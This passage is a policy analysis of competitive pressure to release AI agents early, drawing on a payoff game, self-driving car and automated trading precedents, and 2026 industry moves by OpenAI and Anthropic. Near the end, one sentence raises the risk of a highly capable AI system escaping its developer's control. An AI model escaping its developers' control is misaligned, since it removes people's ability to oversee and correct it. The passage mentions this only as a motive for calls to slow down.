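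He doesn't treat a race as inevitable. Drug companies compete to be first to market without a collapse in safety, and he suggests that regulation, liability and market forces together prevent such a collapse. But a drug company can't legally sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, so the example is better evidence for licensing than for markets. Most software agents don't need a licence.

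### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem that regulation is known to fix. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies all neglected safety because customers and workers couldn't judge the danger and companies could leave others to bear the consequences. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. They expect any AI races to stay within particular sectors and to be fixable in the same way.

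Narayanan and Kapoor think a race among companies to release products carelessly is easiest to stop where people can trace the harm. When a car crashes, people can identify its maker, whose reputation suffers at once. By contrast, researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators acted slowly while TikTok pushed its competitors to copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race towards careless adoption, since accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

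The history supports their remedy more than it supports confidence about timing. Steamboats reached the western rivers of the United States in 1811, but Congress passed only a weak safety law in 1838 and did not pass an effective one, with proper inspections, until 1852. The claim about local harm also fits agents poorly, because OpenAI's agents reached Australian government websites even though no one in Australia had adopted them.

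### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why making companies pay can end a race. Two companies each have an agent that isn't ready, and each must decide whether to wait or release it. The payoffs below are invented profit figures.

| The company's choice | Its profit if the rival waits | Its profit if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Release, paying nothing for the harm | 5 | 2 |
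| Release, paying 3 for the harm | 2 | −1 |

If neither company pays for the harm, each earns more by releasing, whether its rival waits (5 instead of 3) or releases (2 instead of 1). Both therefore release and earn 2 each, although both would have earned 3 by waiting. If each company that releases must pay 3 for the harm, waiting earns more in both cases, so both companies wait out of self-interest.

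The charge must exceed 2 to have this effect. If an agent does 3 units of harm, the company has to bear more than two thirds of it, but developers write contracts that leave them with far less. If the charge is between 1 and 2, each company prefers to release if its rival waits and to wait if its rival releases, so the likely outcome is one premature agent instead of two.

The game has only one round, while real developers compete again with a new model every few months. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, but releases in every later round once the other has released. A company that releases first gains 2 in that round and loses 1 in each later round, so waiting is at least as good if the company values each round at two thirds or more of the one before it. This strategy works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing, and a product launch is much easier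 to see than an agent at work inside a laboratory.

The payoffs are also based on the assumption that releasing first is more profitable than waiting. If customers punished an early failure severely enough, the company that released first might earn 2.5 instead of 5. Each company would then wait if it trusted its rival to wait, and release if it didn't, so credible promises to wait would be enough to hold both back. Real companies don't know which of these games they are playing, because they have to guess both the harm and the reward.

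### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a long delay. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the journey while they worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest run by the US military's research agency. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

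Uber moved faster. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the safety issues in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's 40 cars in Tempe had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months, and that the state bodies responsible had collected no safety data from the companies. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber sold its self-driving unit in late 2020.

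On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended the right of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to operate in the state (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Three weeks earlier, a human-driven car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her while pulling over. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department acted on safety grounds and because Cruise hadn't disclosed the full details of the collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

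Waymo has expanded gradually and is now far ahead. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By September it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

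Evidence about deaths takes much longer to collect. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo reached about that distance in mid-2026, more than five years after opening to the public. So even the most cautious company released its cars without this proof, and limited the risk by starting in a small area.

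### Whether Waymo won by being safer

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safer self-driving car companies did better in the market, partly because they were safer. Cruise's decline supports this, since it lost its permit after a crash and never recovered its position. But they compare only four companies, and even if safety had no effect, the safest would have a one in four chance of also being the most successful. Waymo also had an early start and a very rich owner, while Uber and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up partly because of the cost.

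The regulator did more than the market to stop Cruise's self-driving taxis in California. Nothing suggests that passengers left in large numbers before the DMV intervened. Although Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as small but helpful, the suspension was decisive for Cruise in California. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports that the DMV also cited misrepresentation of safety information, so a more candid company with the same cars might have lasted longer.

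Waymo's freeway service shows that a good safety record doesn't prevent premature release. The company started freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its taxis drove into construction zones. It resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its taxis entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

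On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Customers had shown little sign of concern. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, its best month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October it was still adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Riders may have reasoned that Waymo was safer overall than a human driver, which its figures support. But they had no reason to weigh the danger to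 road workers, who weren't customers.

Tesla is the main problem for the claim that safety wins out over competition. In August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A judge has since upheld the $243 million verdict (IBTimes UK, *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*). Tesla was still appealing in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It also settled a suit over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

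The litigation hasn't stopped Tesla from going further. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an audit that day into how Tesla had certified the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before launch. Tesla still aimed to sell Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxi by end of year* (2026).

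The Cybercab's early record is too short to show whether Tesla launched it too soon. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports eight crashes in federal data published in November. Four involved driverless taxis moving at less than 5 miles per hour and caused no injuries. In the other four, a person was supervising the car. Tesla remains well behind Waymo in driverless taxis, but this may be because its technology took longer to work, not because customers or courts punished it.

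### Automated trading

Financial companies gave software control of real money much faster. By 2010 high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for around half or more of US share trading. A company that made a person approve each trade would have missed nearly all of them. Gwern uses high-frequency trading to explain why traders keep people out of the process, even though this slows intervention when something fails.

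The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 showed how such programs could interact. An investment company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to recent trading volume and without regard to price. High-frequency traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, but it recovered much of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in the futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

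In 2012 the trading company Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August an old program on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Other investors had to rescue the company within days, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

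Knight's loss does not fit well with the theory that companies become careful when they bear the cost of failure. Knight bore most of this loss itself, so its loss share was close to 100%, yet it still neglected a routine check. The two-company game assumes that each company knows what a failure would cost. Knight evidently did not know that a forgotten server could ruin it, so a larger penalty would have changed little.

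A program that halted all orders once Knight's position passed a set limit could have stopped the loss early without slowing normal trades. US regulators had already adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have automatic risk controls, and in 2013 they fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Soon after the Flash Crash, they also introduced trading pauses for individual shares, followed by limits on how far a share's price could move within a few minutes. The failures led to tighter limits on the programs, but trading stayed automated, without a return to human approval.

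### Which precedent fits software agents

Software agents share some features with each precedent, and the mixture depends on the work.

| Feature | Self-driving cars | Automated trading | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Direct and often severe | None directly | Rare in office work, possible in medicine or infrastructure |
| Permission before release | Required in California; carmakers certify their own vehicles under federal rules | Brokers register, but regulators don't approve each algorithm | Usually none |
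| Reversibility | Nobody can undo an injury | Exchanges cancel some trades and let most stand | Easy for most code, impossible for leaked data |
| Speed of copying | Slow, because each taxi costs money to build and each city needs preparation | Almost immediate | Almost immediate |

For most office work, agents are more like trading programs than self-driving cars. A developer can offer a new agent to millions of customers in a day without asking a regulator, whereas Waymo needed nearly six years to expand from one metropolitan area to 14 cities. An agent's mistakes also tend to lose money or data, which attracts less attention than a death. Companies have released customer-service agents widely and frequently rolled them back, following the same pattern of adding controls after failures.

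Agents that prescribe drugs or operate a power station are more like cars, because their mistakes can kill people, regulators already supervise the work, and the victims are easier to identify. A long delay before release is much more likely for these agents, whatever competitors do.

Trading programs are easier to control than general-purpose agents. They can do little except place and cancel orders, so a limit on price, quantity or total position covers most of the ways they can fail. An agent with email, a browser and a company's files can fail in ways that no single limit covers. The trading precedent is therefore stronger evidence that agents will be released early than that adequate controls will quickly follow.

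### Money and rivals in 2026

The leading developers now have a lot of revenue to lose by waiting. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that its recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $9.6 billion in 50 days, the time between its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of the next version. If the gap had cost it 5% of that revenue, a percentage chosen only for illustration, it would have lost about $480 million.

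Investors add to the pressure. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year. It claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. These circumstances gave OpenAI strong reasons not to look slow, though they don't prove that it hurried.

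In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence against the last premise, because a developer known for caution made its restraint depend on its rivals' progress. Anthropic still paused some of its training in August, so competition hadn't ruled out short delays.

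Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, limit how much a longer delay could achieve. They are about four months behind the best closed models, so a developer that holds a model back for 50 days still releases it before an open-weight model of similar ability appears. If it waits six months, customers might already be using an open-weight equivalent, without its developer's monitoring and with no way for that developer to switch it off. But four months is only an average for general ability, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on tests while being less reliable in long jobs.

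The White House has done little to relieve the pressure. President Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In the game's terms, the accord calls for both companies to wait but doesn't change what either would earn by releasing.

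### Why developers asked to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace their work and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

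If releasing agents early reliably hurt companies in the market, a cautious company wouldn't need its competitors' agreement. It could wait and take their customers when their agents failed. A company that asks everyone to slow down presumably expects to lose by slowing down alone. Amodei treated the two kinds of step differently, as Anthropic took on the evaluators by itself but wanted the slowdown to be collective. This suggests that the company can accept the burden of inspection but not falling behind its competitors.

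The request has other possible explanations. A slowdown would help whichever companies were ahead when it began, and strict rules would most burden small developers and those that publish open-weight models. Publicity and the prospect of regulation may also have motivated the request, as they may have motivated the pauses. Those who publicly call for restraint give up nothing until somebody accepts the proposal.

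Amodei and Altman may also have been thinking of the risk that a much more capable system escapes its developer's control. Customers can stop buying an agent that botches invoices, but their buying decisions can't account for that larger risk. Someone could therefore believe that the market handles ordinary unreliability well and still want a coordinated slowdown. This makes Amodei and Altman's call weaker evidence about refund agents than about the most capable models.

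An agreement would also be difficult to make. Competitors that jointly delay their products risk breaking US antitrust law, so they might need the government's permission, and the current government prefers speed. They would also need to check each other's internal work, which the embedded evaluators could do if the companies let them share what they found. So far each developer has decided for itself when to pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic each resumed work without a public commitment from the other to wait.
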